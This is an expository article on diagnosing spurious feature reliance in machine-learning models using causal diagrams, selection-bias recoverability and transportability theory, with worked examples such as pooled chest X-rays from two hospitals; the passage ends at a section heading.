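# Diagnosing spurious feature reliance with transportability and selection-bias theory

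## What machine learning means by shortcuts, confounding and shift

Spurious feature reliance is a fault in which a machine-learning model predicts a label from an input feature that accompanies the label in the training data but not everywhere people will use the model. Machine-learning researchers describe this fault with several loosely defined terms. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, has stricter terms, and two of its theories apply directly to the problem. Transportability theory covers when a finding from one population holds in another. Selection-bias theory covers what researchers can still learn from a dataset when some units were more likely than others to enter it.

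In a much-cited paper, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. On new images from the same institutions, the model reached an AUC of 0.931. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) On images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, its AUC was 0.815. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a network could predict the disease fairly well just by recognising the hospital. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of images from those two institutions, and its heat maps highlighted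 a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

Papers describe the pneumonia model's failure in different terms. Zech and colleagues attribute it to confounding in their preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018). Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call it shortcut learning. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, use it to illustrate a spurious correlation, and Subbaswamy and Saria (2020), in *I-SPEC*, use it to illustrate dataset shift. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) combines two of these terms, proposing to remedy dataset shift with models "invariant to confounders that may shift across hospitals".

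These terms name different kinds of things. A confounder is a variable in the world, a spurious correlation is a pattern in a dataset, a shortcut is a rule inside a model, and a shift is a difference between two distributions. One failure can involve all four, which may be why authors so easily use one term for another. Authors sometimes misdescribe the evidence too. Ye and colleagues write that pneumonia models rely on the metal tokens, but the heat maps came from the network that identified hospitals, and that network could also identify them from most other regions of the image.

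### The definitions in use

Geirhos and colleagues define a decision rule as any mapping from inputs to labels. Many rules fit the training data. Fewer also work on test images from the same distribution (i.i.d. images, for "independent and identically distributed"), and fewer still work on out-of-distribution images, which differ systematically from the training set. They call a rule a shortcut if it works on i.i.d. test images but fails on out-of-distribution ones.

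Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate a shortcut with a small network that sorts stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned location, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the layout changed. A rule based on shape would also have fitted the training pictures, as would one based on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No i.i.d. test could have told the three rules apart. The definition of a shortcut leaves open which out-of-distribution test counts, and they concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder".

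*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) found that shortcuts still had no agreed formal definition. It lists three definitions in use: a feature that works on i.i.d. data but fails under shift, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can break. The paper's own definition compares two features to determine which one the model relies on more wrongly. Li, Gai and Zhang prove that, under this definition, if some feature fully determines the label, every classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut. Awkwardly, a model that errs because it had too little training data would then count as having a shortcut, just like a model that bases its predictions on which hospital an image came from.

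In the older statistical sense, a correlation is spurious if two variables vary together although neither affects the other. This does not imply that the correlation will stop holding. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both the range of the tide and the brightness of the night, so their correlation is spurious, but it is still a good basis for prediction.

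Machine-learning authors usually define spurious correlations by what changes or fails under distribution shift, not by what causes them. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) divides the input into a core part and a spurious part, where P(core|y) is the same in training and testing but P(spurious|y) is not. This definition makes no reference to causes. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) define the term by failure under "natural" shifts, which include a stop sign with chipped edges but not a green one. Only afterwards do they give confounders as the frequent reason.

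Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations and counted what the papers meant by "spurious". In 126 papers it meant that the correlation did not generalise to new data, in 104 that it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it was harmful, and in 53 that a human would not use it, with some papers counted more than once. Only 12 papers, or 4%, used a causal definition. The correlation used by the pneumonia model is arguably spurious in all of these senses, but each sense requires different evidence. Testing the model at another hospital would show whether the correlation generalises, but would reveal little about whether a radiologist would use it. No correlation holds in every population, yet Bell and Wang complain that authors who appeal to generalisation rarely specify which populations they mean.

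Of these terms, "confounder" is the most confusing for readers from medicine. In epidemiology, a confounder is a common cause of the two variables under study. Many machine-learning papers use the word for the shortcut feature itself, and some use it for both. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compare ways to stop a network from using, for instance, a patient's sex to detect fluid around the lungs. In their causal diagram, the confounder is a third variable that affects both the disease label and the sex label, but in their methods section it is the sex label itself. They also describe shortcut learning as the use of "spurious correlations or confounding factors" and illustrate it with a correlation that reverses at test time, which they call distribution shift. This ambiguity doesn't affect the benchmark, because its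 methods only need to know which label to suppress, but it makes it harder for readers to tell where the correlation came from. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) uses the term more carefully. It explicitly adopts the causal sense of confounding and lists selection bias and reverse causation as separate sources of non-causal association.

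Distribution shift is the broadest term. It covers any difference between the joint distribution P(X,Y) in training and in use, where X is the input and Y the label. The joint distribution factors in two ways, as P(X)P(Y|X) and as P(Y)P(X|Y), and the standard types come from letting one factor change while the other stays fixed. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give medical examples:

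- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays. A model trained on younger patients meets older ones.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays. A new treatment protocol alters the outcomes of patients who look the same on paper.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays. The disease is commoner at one hospital but presents identically.
- Anti-causal feature shift: P(X|Y) changes and P(Y) stays. Different scanners render the same pathology differently.

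Papers differ in both the name and the formal definition they give label shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls it "prior probability shift". *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) fixed. Because P(y) is the sum over x of P(y|x)P(x), such a change requires P(X) to change too, so this definition describes a covariate shift.

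Suppose a certain shadow appears on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without, at every hospital. By Bayes' rule, the probability of pneumonia given the shadow is about 81% where the prevalence is 34.2% and about 9% where it is 1.2%. Under ordinary label shift, a model must therefore change the probability it assigns to the same image when the prevalence changes, which the transport paper's definition does not require.

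### Correlations from the world and from sampling

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) surveys research that uses the three terms in its title or a fourth, "Clever Hans behaviour", named after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was watching its questioners' faces. Steinmann and colleagues hold that all four terms describe one underlying problem, and they try to standardise the vocabulary. Under their definitions, someone first decides which input features are relevant to the task. Any correlation between the label and another feature is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. They would reserve "confounder" for its causal meaning.

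They then divide spurious correlations by origin. Their running example is a model that sorts pictures of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so the link between a watery background and the label is *world-induced*. If a photographer's signature happened to appear only on the waterbird pictures, its link to the label would be *sampling-induced*, meaning that it exists in the dataset but not in the world the dataset came from. A larger and properly random sample of birds would remove the signature's correlation with the label, but not the water's.

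It also has weaknesses. Relevance depends on the stated task, as Steinmann and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if the aim were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the plumage spurious. The sampling side combines selection bias, measurement error and deliberate tampering, which need largely different remedies. The hospital's mark fits neither side well. Sicker patients do go to particular hospitals, which is a fact about the world, but the strength of the mark's link to pneumonia in the training data came from the decision to pool two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates.

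### Causal diagrams, paths and the do-operator

Causal inference starts from a causal diagram, which consists of variables and arrows. An arrow from A to B means that setting A to a different value would change the probabilities of B with all else held constant. Omitting an arrow assumes that there is no direct effect. A simplified version of an example from Butler and colleagues is smoking → lung cancer → weight loss. With no other arrows, the diagram implies that among patients with lung cancer, knowing who smoked gives no information about who lost weight. This is called *conditional independence* and is written P(weight loss|cancer, smoking) = P(weight loss|cancer).

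A *common cause* has arrows to two other variables and makes them vary together. Smoking stains the fingers and causes lung cancer, so stained fingers predict cancer, but cleaning them does not prevent it. Among people who smoke equally, the association disappears.

A *collider* is a variable on which two arrows converge, and conditioning on it can create an association between its causes rather than remove one. Suppose that pneumonia and broken legs each affect 10% of a town independently, and that the hospital admits everyone who has either condition and nobody else. In the town, a broken leg gives no information about pneumonia. Among admitted patients, 10% of those with a broken leg have pneumonia, compared with 100% of those without one, because pneumonia is the only other reason for admission. Admission is the collider, and looking only at admitted patients has created an association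 between two unrelated conditions.

These cases combine into one rule about *paths*. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at examples that have the same value of that variable.

- A chain or common cause leaves the path open, and conditioning on that variable blocks it.
- A collider blocks the path, and conditioning on the collider, or on something it causes, opens it.

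A path is blocked if any point on it is blocked. If every path between two variables is blocked, the diagram implies that they are independent. If at least one is open, we should expect an association. For example, the path from stained fingers through smoking to cancer is open in the general population, but looking only at people who have never smoked blocks it. The path from broken leg through hospital admission to pneumonia is blocked in the town as a whole, and looking only at patients on the ward opens it.

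An analyst can condition on a collider just by using a dataset that was already selected on it, such as a dataset of inpatients, which includes only people who were admitted to hospital. Causal diagrams represent this selection with an inclusion indicator, which has arrows pointing into it. They use a separate selection node to mark a mechanism that may differ between two populations, with an arrow pointing from the node to that mechanism.

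In causal terms, a "shortcut feature" can be defined as a feature connected to the label by at least one open path that does not hold where the model will be used. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) discusses a model, trained on hospitalised patients, that predicted death from pneumonia and rated asthmatic patients as less likely to die. The model was originally meant for deciding whom to admit. The path from asthma to survival presumably ran through the care that admitted patients receive, which patients have not yet had when the admission decision is made.

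The last tool separates seeing from doing. P(y|x) is the probability of y among cases where x occurred. P(y|do(x)) is the probability of y if someone set x by intervention. On the diagram, as Subbaswamy and Saria explain, do(x) deletes every arrow into X and leaves the rest alone. Oxygen treatment shows why this matters. Doctors give oxygen mostly to severe cases, so severity has an arrow to oxygen and another to death:

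P(death|oxygen) = Σ P(death|oxygen, severity) P(severity|oxygen)

P(death|do(oxygen)) = Σ P(death|oxygen, severity) P(severity)

Suppose half of patients are severely ill, and doctors give oxygen to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Oxygen cuts deaths from 30% to 20% in severe cases and from 4% to 2% in mild ones. Yet in the records, 16.4% of patients on oxygen die, compared with 9.2% of the others, so oxygen looks harmful. This is because most of the patients who get it are severely ill. If doctors gave oxygen to everyone, 11% of patients would die, compared with 17% if they gave it to no one.

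### What a better vocabulary would have to do

This machinery is useful for image models because failures with different causes can look alike. Butler and colleagues point out that P(Y|X) may change because a mechanism changed, because a hidden common cause became more or less frequent, or because selection distorted the data. They imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital, where the inputs have a different distribution. Engineers reweight the training data to match that distribution, but performance barely changes. The second hospital uses different monitors, and the remedy is to calibrate them. This example is hypothetical, so it is not evidence for their claim.

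*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) makes a similar distinction for detectors of faked voices. It holds that domain shift degrades any model, whereas a shortcut causes a selective failure. According to the paper, engineers typically respond to domain shift with data augmentation (altered copies of the training examples), but diagnosing a shortcut requires changing the suspect factor while leaving the genuine signal unchanged.

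Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), however, conclude in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* that the origin of a shortcut matters less than whether the training environments expose its instability. They created shortcuts in three text datasets by three mechanisms: the label generated the feature, a hidden common cause linked the two, or selection on a collider linked them. They then trained classifiers by invariant risk minimisation, which uses data from several environments and penalises a model whose predictions could be improved separately in each. When the shortcut reversed at test time, this method beat standard training in all nine combinations of dataset and mechanism, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points.

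Causal diagnosis would often be unnecessary if that held generally, but the experiments favored the method. The researchers built each pair of environments so that the shortcut varied in strength while the real signal stayed the same. When the two environments are statistically identical, the method reduces to ordinary training. A hospital with only its own X-rays has no such pair, and choosing environments that will expose a shortcut requires some idea of what produces it.

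We can therefore test fairly concretely whether the causal terms are more useful than "shortcut". Suppose two models lose the same amount of accuracy in a new place. The causal terms are more useful only if they help us correctly predict differences in how the two models will behave, or choose different remedies that work for each.

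## Three formal questions about one dataset

Suppose that in some dataset y is common wherever x occurs. A person who relies on this pattern can go wrong in three ways. Setting x might not bring about y. The pattern might be missing from the population that supplied the data, because some of its members were likelier than others to get into the dataset. Or the pattern might be real in that population but not in the one where somebody wants to use it. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, call these problems confounding bias, selection bias and transportability bias. Each is a gap between a probability that the data supply and another that the question is about:

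- With confounding bias, the data supply P(y|x), but the question is about P(y|do(x)).
- With selection bias, the data supply P(y|x, R=1), where the inclusion indicator R is 1 for every unit that entered the dataset, but the question is about the whole source population.
- When transport fails, the data supply a result for the source population, but the question is about the target population. A star marks the target's probabilities, as in P*(y|do(x)).

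These problems can occur together. Hafer and Marx (2025), in *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias*, imagine a bank that wants to know how income affects the chance of defaulting on a loan. Its records cover only people it lent to, which is selection. Financial literacy affects both income and default but was not recorded, so it is an unmeasured confounder. If the bank applied its findings in another country, it would also face a transport problem.

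### Confounding bias and the adjustment formula

Confounding bias is the difference between two sums, where Σz means adding up over all values of z:

P(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|x,z) P(z)

P(y|x) = Σz P(y|x,z) P(z|x)

The first is the *adjustment formula*. It differs from the observed conditional probability only in the weights it gives to the values of z. In the earlier oxygen example, where z was the severity of the illness, severe cases had too much weight in the records. The death rate among patients on oxygen was 5.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if every patient had received oxygen, and that difference is the confounding bias.

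The adjustment formula is valid only for a suitable choice of z. The *backdoor criterion* requires that z include nothing that x affects and that it block every path between x and y that has an arrow pointing at x. Those paths carry association that does not come from x. Adjusting for more variables is not always safer. A variable can be a common cause on one path and a collider on another, so adjusting for it alone would block the first path and open the second.

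If nobody recorded a suitable z, an analyst can sometimes compute the effect using a variable on the causal path from x to y instead. The general method is the *do-calculus*, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). Depending on which paths are blocked, the rules allow an analyst to drop an observation, treat an intervention as an observation, or drop an intervention. If repeated use of the rules removes every "do", ordinary data are enough to compute the effect, which is then *identifiable*. Formally, an effect is identifiable if any two causal models that share the diagram and produce the same data also give the same effect.

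### Selection bias and recoverability

Selection bias comes from how units entered the dataset. Bareinboim and Pearl's example is a study of how a training programme affects earnings, in which people who earn more are more likely to report their earnings. Average earnings therefore come out too high. The size of the error depends on how many low earners did not answer, and the survey does not record that number. The problem would be milder if only taking the programme affected who answered, perhaps because the organisers stay in touch with their trainees. The survey would then include too many trainees, but their earnings would be typical of trainees, so comparing them with everyone else would still be fair.

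Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, show that in general P(y|x) is recoverable from the selected data alone if and only if Y is independent of R given X, where X can be several variables. On the diagram, conditioning on X must block every path between Y and R. P(y|x) then equals P(y|x, R=1), and the selected data need no correction. Otherwise, P(y|x) can't be calculated from the selected data without stronger assumptions, such as a particular mathematical form for the relationship.

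A randomised experiment removes confounding but not selection bias. Bareinboim and colleagues add that researchers can rarely detect this bias from the data.

Selection also makes confounding harder to remove. Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, draw a diagram in which any of three sets of variables would remove the confounding in a full sample, but only one of them works in a selected sample. The adjustment formula requires P(z), and selection distorts P(z) for the other two sets. Outside data can help. If a census gives P(z) for the whole population, researchers can combine it with the selected data:

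P(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|x,z,R=1) P(z)

This works if z meets the backdoor criterion and if x and z together block every path between y and R. Hünermund and Bareinboim illustrate it with James Heckman's work on women's wages. Wages are recorded only for women who have jobs, but education, children and household assets are recorded for all the women. The effect is recoverable if these variables account for every link between wages and having a job. Heckman's model allowed for unrecorded factors that affect both, in which case recovering the effect requires further assumptions.

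### One letter for two things

The original papers use S both for the inclusion indicator and for a difference between two populations, sometimes in the same paper. In Bareinboim and Pearl's review, S=1 means "in the sample" in one part and S=s* means "in the target population" in another. In *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (2011), Pearl and Bareinboim use S for a difference between populations and warn in a footnote that in their work on selection the arrows point towards S instead. Hünermund and Bareinboim also explain the two uses in footnotes, but they call both kinds of graph "selection diagrams". From here on, R is the inclusion indicator, S is a selection node, and a selection diagram is a graph that contains selection nodes.

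The direction of the arrows matters because R is an effect and S is a cause. If both the disease and the hospital influence who enters a dataset, R is a collider between them, and anyone who uses the dataset conditions on it. S cannot be a collider because no arrows point at it. Changing the value of S replaces one population's mechanism with the other's.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use S only for differences that arise in nature. If two samples differ because researchers drew them by different criteria, Pearl and Bareinboim call this sampling selection bias. This resembles the earlier division between world-induced and sampling-induced correlations. Arrows allow finer distinctions, though, because the strength of a single correlation can come partly from a real difference and partly from the sampling.

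### Los Angeles and New York

A selection diagram consists of the causal diagram that the two populations share, plus an arrow from a selection node to each variable whose mechanism or unrecorded causes might differ between the populations. Omitting an arrow is a stronger claim than including one, because it assumes that the mechanism is the same in both populations.

In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, researchers tested a treatment in a randomised trial in Los Angeles, and somebody now wants to use it in New York. The data from both cities include a characteristic z, whose distribution differs between them. Pearl and Bareinboim give no figures, so suppose that 60% of treated people recover if z is low and 30% if z is high. Suppose also that z is high for 30% of people in Los Angeles and 60% in New York. If everyone in Los Angeles takes the treatment, 51% recover. The problem is to predict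 the corresponding recovery rate in New York.

Suppose that z is age, and that New Yorkers really are older. The selection node points at age and at nothing else. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Split the New York result by age: P*(y|do(x)) = Σz P*(y|do(x),z) P*(z|do(x)).
2. Replace P*(y|do(x),z) with the Los Angeles figure P(y|do(x),z), because the cities differ only in age, and each term already holds age fixed.
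3. Replace P*(z|do(x)) with P*(z), because the treatment changes nobody's age.

The result is the best-known *transport formula*:

P*(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|do(x),z) P*(z)

The transport formula combines the trial results from Los Angeles with the ages of New Yorkers and gives 42% for New York. Its second step relies on *s-admissibility*. A set of variables Z is s-admissible if Y is independent of S given Z and X in the diagram with every arrow into X deleted. The formula holds for any recorded s-admissible set that the treatment does not affect.

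Now suppose z is language skill. Skill affects neither the treatment nor recovery, but it rises with age, which nobody recorded. The two cities have the same mix of ages, but New Yorkers acquire the skill younger. The selection node now points at skill, and the right formula is P*(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x)). The recovery rate under treatment in New York should therefore be 51%, as in Los Angeles. Reweighting by skill would wrongly give 42%.

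The reweighting fails because skill is related to age differently in each city. Suppose the highly skilled in Los Angeles are exactly the older people, who make up 30% of the city. In New York, all the older people are also highly skilled, but they make up only half of the highly skilled. So 45% of highly skilled New Yorkers would recover, not the 30% used in the reweighting. The diagram's path from the selection node to recovery is S → skill ← age → recovery. Skill is a collider on this path, so the path is blocked unless we condition on skill.

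The two stories have the same recorded numbers and differ only in the position of S. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that any probabilities P(x,y,z) compatible with the language diagram are also compatible with the age diagram. Therefore, no statistical test on those three variables can show which formula to use. Choosing the formula requires knowing or assuming why the cities differ.

A third version makes z a biological marker that the treatment changes, such as cholesterol. A trial finds that a drug lowers cholesterol and that cholesterol predicts heart disease. Manufacturers then sell other products that lower cholesterol, so people's cholesterol no longer responds to the drug as it did in the trial. If nothing unrecorded affects both who takes the drug and their cholesterol, the formula becomes

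P*(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|do(x),z) P*(z|x)

The weights now come from the cholesterol levels of people in the new population who take the drug, not from the population at large.

Some differences between populations are harmless. If New Yorkers differ only in being more eager to seek the treatment, S points at x, and the trial result carries over unchanged. The trial assigned the treatment at random, so people's own preferences did not affect its result.

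Hünermund and Bareinboim discuss a trial in two Indian cities, Vadodara and Mumbai, that gave schools an extra teacher for children who had fallen behind. The gains in mathematics were similar in both cities, but the gains in language were smaller in Mumbai. The researchers who ran the trial attributed this to better initial reading skills in Mumbai, where families were richer and schools were better equipped. If income is the only relevant difference, researchers can calculate the effect in Mumbai without a second trial by reweighting the Vadodara results for each income level to match Mumbai's income distribution. Other differences between populations make it impossible to transfer the result.

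However, one unrecorded variable would rule this out. Suppose the parents' schooling affects both family income and the child's results. Without conditioning on income, the path S → income → results is open. Conditioning on income blocks that path but opens S → income ← parents' schooling → results. Therefore no s-admissible set exists, and in this diagram the effect is not transportable no matter how much data the researchers collect.

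"Failure of transport" can therefore mean either that a result does not carry over unchanged or that no formula can carry it over. Pearl and Bareinboim call a result *directly transportable* if it is the same in both populations. In the age version, the treatment's effect is transportable, but not directly. They call an effect *trivially transportable* if data from the target alone are enough to compute it.

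All of this requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram does, as Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge. The analyst must know which mechanisms the two populations share. An analyst who doesn't can add a selection node to every variable, but can then compute only the effects for the target that are already obtainable from its own data.

### One dataset from two hospitals

Image datasets have the same ambiguity. Suppose researchers pool equal numbers of chest X-rays from hospitals A and B. At both hospitals, a pale patch called an opacity appears on 80% of the images from sick patients and 10% of those from healthy ones. In the dataset, 40% of the patients from A and 5% of those from B are sick. Each hospital puts its own identifying mark on its images.

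Of every 1,000 images from A, 400 come from sick patients, and 320 of those show an opacity. Of the 600 images from healthy patients, 60 also show an opacity. A model that uses both the opacity and the mark will learn that 84% of images with an opacity and A's mark (320 of 380) come from sick patients. The same calculation for B's mark gives 30%.

There are at least two ways in which such a dataset could have come about. In the *prevalence story*, the dataset is a fair sample, and A really does have more sick patients, perhaps because it serves a district with more pneumonia. The figure of 84% is then right at A, and a doctor there would do well to use it. Now take a third hospital, C, whose mark looks much like A's but where only 5% of patients are sick. The model still gives 84% for an opaque image, but the true figure is 30%. The selection node points at the disease, because how common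 the disease is differs between source and target. (Strictly, the 84% is a prediction and not an effect, and predictions have transport rules of their own.)

In the *curation story*, 10% of patients are sick at both hospitals. At A, the people who assembled the dataset kept all the sick patients but only one in six of the healthy ones. Out of 1,000 patients, that leaves 100 sick and 150 healthy, so 40% of A's share of the dataset is sick. At B, they kept all the healthy patients but only 47% of the sick ones, which leaves 47 sick and 900 healthy out of 1,000, or 5% sick. The proportions in the dataset are the same as before, but now 84% is wrong even at A, so the model fails without being moved to a new hospital. Among 1,000 actual patients at A, 80 sick people and 90 healthy ones have an opacity, so the true figure is 80 out of 170, or 47%.

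| | Prevalence story | Curation story |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are sick at A and at B | 40% and 5% | 10% and 10% |
| Opaque image with A's mark: chance of disease in the dataset | 84% | 84% |
| Opaque image with A's mark: true chance at A | 84% | 47% |
| Opaque image with B's mark: chance of disease in the dataset | 30% | 30% |
| Opaque image with B's mark: true chance at B | 30% | 47% |
| Patients who would be sick if someone put A's mark on every image | 22.5% | 10% |

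The last row concerns confounding. In both stories, changing the mark on an X-ray does not affect whether the patient is sick. In the prevalence story, 22.5% of the two hospitals' patients are sick, and the figure would be the same if every image carried A's mark. Among patients whose images do carry it, 40% are sick. The confounding bias is therefore 17.5 points, and it arises along the path mark ← hospital → disease. The curation story has no confounding bias, because 10% of patients are sick whichever mark their images carry. The phrase "confounding by hospital" is therefore accurate only for the prevalence story. In the curation story, the mark and disease are associated only in the dataset, along the path mark ← hospital → R ← disease, which is open because everyone in the dataset has R=1.

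The adjustment formula cannot produce the 22.5% by itself. To adjust for the hospital, we would need the disease rate among B's patients whose images carry A's mark, and there are no such images. The figure comes from the diagram, which has no arrow from the mark to the disease.

The curators looked at the diagnosis when choosing patients, so the diagram has an arrow from disease to R, and by the recoverability rule the chance of disease given the image can't be recovered from the dataset alone. The chance of an opacity given the disease can be, because R is independent of the opacity once we know the diagnosis and the hospital. The opacity rates of 80% for sick patients and 10% for healthy ones are therefore sound. If the hospital's admission records show that 10% of its patients are sick, Bayes' rule gives the correct 47% chance of disease given an opacity. The curators' notes would also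 be enough to correct the estimate. The curators kept one healthy patient in six, so the dataset's odds of disease at A are six times too high, and dividing the odds of 320 to 60 by six again gives 47%. This repair would fail if the curators had also preferred images with a clear opacity, since R would then depend on the opacity too.

The curation also leaves the odds ratio unchanged. Bareinboim and Pearl note that the odds ratio can sometimes be recovered when the difference in risk cannot. At A, the odds of disease are 36 times as high with an opacity as without one, both in the dataset and among the actual patients. The difference in risk is 71 percentage points in the dataset but 45 among the patients. A study that reported only the odds ratio would be correct, but its readers could still badly misjudge how likely a given patient was to have the disease.

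Analyzing the pooled images cannot distinguish the two stories, and neither can testing the model on images held back from the same dataset, which would confirm the 84% in both. An unselected series of new patients at A would distinguish them, because the model's figure for opaque images would be accurate in the prevalence story and far too high in the curation story. If the prevalence story is true, using the model at C requires knowing C's rate of disease. If the curation story is true, the model needs correcting even at A.

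Hiding the mark from the model would not fix it in either story. The model would then predict 70% for every opaque image. In the prevalence story, that is too low for A and too high for B. In the curation story, it is too high for both. At C, the prediction would still be 40 points too high.

### What the completeness theorems guarantee

For most of these questions, researchers have algorithms that take a diagram and a list of the available data and return either a formula or a failure. An algorithm is *sound* if every formula it returns is correct, and *complete* if it finds a formula whenever one exists. If a complete algorithm fails, then two causal models exist that share the diagram and match all the available data but give different answers, so a larger sample would not help.

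In the curation story, suppose that 25% of A's patients were sick and the curators had kept half of the healthy ones. 40% of A's patients in the dataset would still be sick, but the true figure for an opaque image at A would be 73% instead of 47%. Someone who has only the dataset and the diagram cannot tell which figure is correct.

Complete methods now exist for several of these problems. Two groups proved in 2006 that the do-calculus is complete for effects within one population. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) did the same for transport from a single source. When its algorithm fails, it returns the part of the diagram responsible for the failure. The 2014 rule for recovering P(y|x) is also complete. For recovering causal effects from selected data, Hünermund and Bareinboim credit Correa and colleagues (2019) with the completeness proof.

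These guarantees hold only if the diagram is right, and they assume unlimited data and ignore measurement error. They also describe the worst case, because they allow the variables to interact in any way. Pearl and Bareinboim note that if researchers can assume, for example, that some effects are additive, they may be able to transport results that the general theory rules out. When a result is "not transportable", the source's answer may therefore still be close to the truth in the target, but the diagram and the data can't guarantee that it is.

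Rabel and Runge (2026), in *Symmetries and Causality*, question a 2014 proof about transport from several sources when researchers can experiment on only some variables in each source. The proof describes a pattern that should appear in the diagrams whenever an effect is not transportable, and the published definition of this pattern requires a certain directed path. Rabel and Runge give a small example in which the effect cannot be computed but no such path exists, so the criterion as printed would not detect this case. They also consider other parts of the definition unclear, could not find the appendix with the detailed proofs online, and offer a reworded definition.

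This has a precedent in the 2006 work, which stated that a similar pattern, called a hedge, appears whenever an effect is not identifiable. *When does the ID algorithm fail?* (Shpitser, 2023) showed with a simple counterexample that the statement was incorrect as written. The algorithm was still sound and complete, and only the description of its failures needed repair. Rabel and Runge think the theorem about several sources has the same problem. They present no effect that its algorithm wrongly gives up on, and they report that their own method seems to succeed and fail in the same cases. This is only modest support, since they only sketch the proof and the comparison relies on their reworded definition.

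The doubt therefore affects how much to trust a result of "impossible" when there are several sources with limited experiments. The transport formulas for New York still hold, because they follow from a few lines of do-calculus and would be correct even if no algorithm were complete. The conclusion about the curated dataset also holds, because the two prevalences of 10% and 25% prove that the images alone cannot give the answer.

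## What transport theory says about a predictor

A classifier trained on chest X-rays estimates P(y|x), the probability of disease y given image x, which is not a causal effect. Its users do not conclude that a hospital's metal token causes pneumonia. P(y|do(x)) would be useless to a radiologist, because altering an image does not change whether the patient is ill. A classifier's failure at a new hospital is therefore not obviously a failed causal conclusion.

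The developers wrongly conclude that P*(y|x) = P(y|x), and so that the model's predicted probabilities will still be right at the new hospital. Although this equation involves only distributions, without data from the new hospital it can be justified only by a causal assumption. The developers must assume that the hospitals differ only in ways that are irrelevant to y once the image x is known. On a selection diagram, this means that x blocks every path between the selection nodes and y.

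Saying that a prediction holds elsewhere is different from saying that a stable mechanism links the feature to the label. Moonlight helps predict the tides on any coast, although neither affects the other. Pneumonia may produce opacities in the same way everywhere, but a patient with an opacity is less likely to have pneumonia where the disease is rarer, as in the two-hospital example.

### Transporting a conditional probability

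Correa and Bareinboim (2019), in *From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions*, work out when P*(y|x) can be computed without a full dataset from the target. A relation such as P(y|x) is *statistically transportable* if the source data, limited data from the target and the two populations' causal diagrams together determine it for the target.

Their example is an internet company that wants to predict sales (y) from the format of an advert (x) in a new country. A customer's age (w) affects both which format the company shows and whether the customer buys. They give no figures, so suppose that half the customers at home are young. The company shows a video to 80% of the young and 20% of the old. Of those who see it, 10% of the young and 30% of the old buy the product. Most viewers are young, so 14% of viewers buy. If only the mix of ages differs abroad,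 the formula is

P*(y|x) = Σw P(y|x,w) P(x|w) P*(w) / Σw P(x|w) P*(w)

The only new information the company needs is the age distribution P*(w), which a census can supply. If the company instead changes its policy on who sees which advert, P*(x|w) replaces P(x|w), and the age distribution can come from the source. If buying behaviour differs, the company has to collect new sales data and start again.

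| What differs abroad | Needed from the target | Viewers of the video who buy | Customers who would buy if everyone saw the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 14% | 20% |
| 80% of customers are old | Ages | 20% | 26% |
| The video goes to 20% of the young and 80% of the old | Advert policy | 26% | 20% |
| Buying behaviour | New sales records | Unknown | Unknown |

In the row for a new advert policy, the effect of showing everyone the video is the same in both countries, so it is directly transportable, but the prediction nearly doubles and is not. The stable figure of 20% would also be a poor forecast abroad, where 26% of the people who actually see the video buy.

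Correa and Bareinboim's general algorithm splits P*(y|x) into factors, each covering a group of variables. If no selection node points into a group, the algorithm takes that factor from the source. Otherwise it needs target data on the group, and it reports failure if there are none. They prove that the algorithm is complete. Analysts may therefore have to measure something in the target that the classifier never uses, such as the customers' ages here.

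### What makes a feature a shortcut
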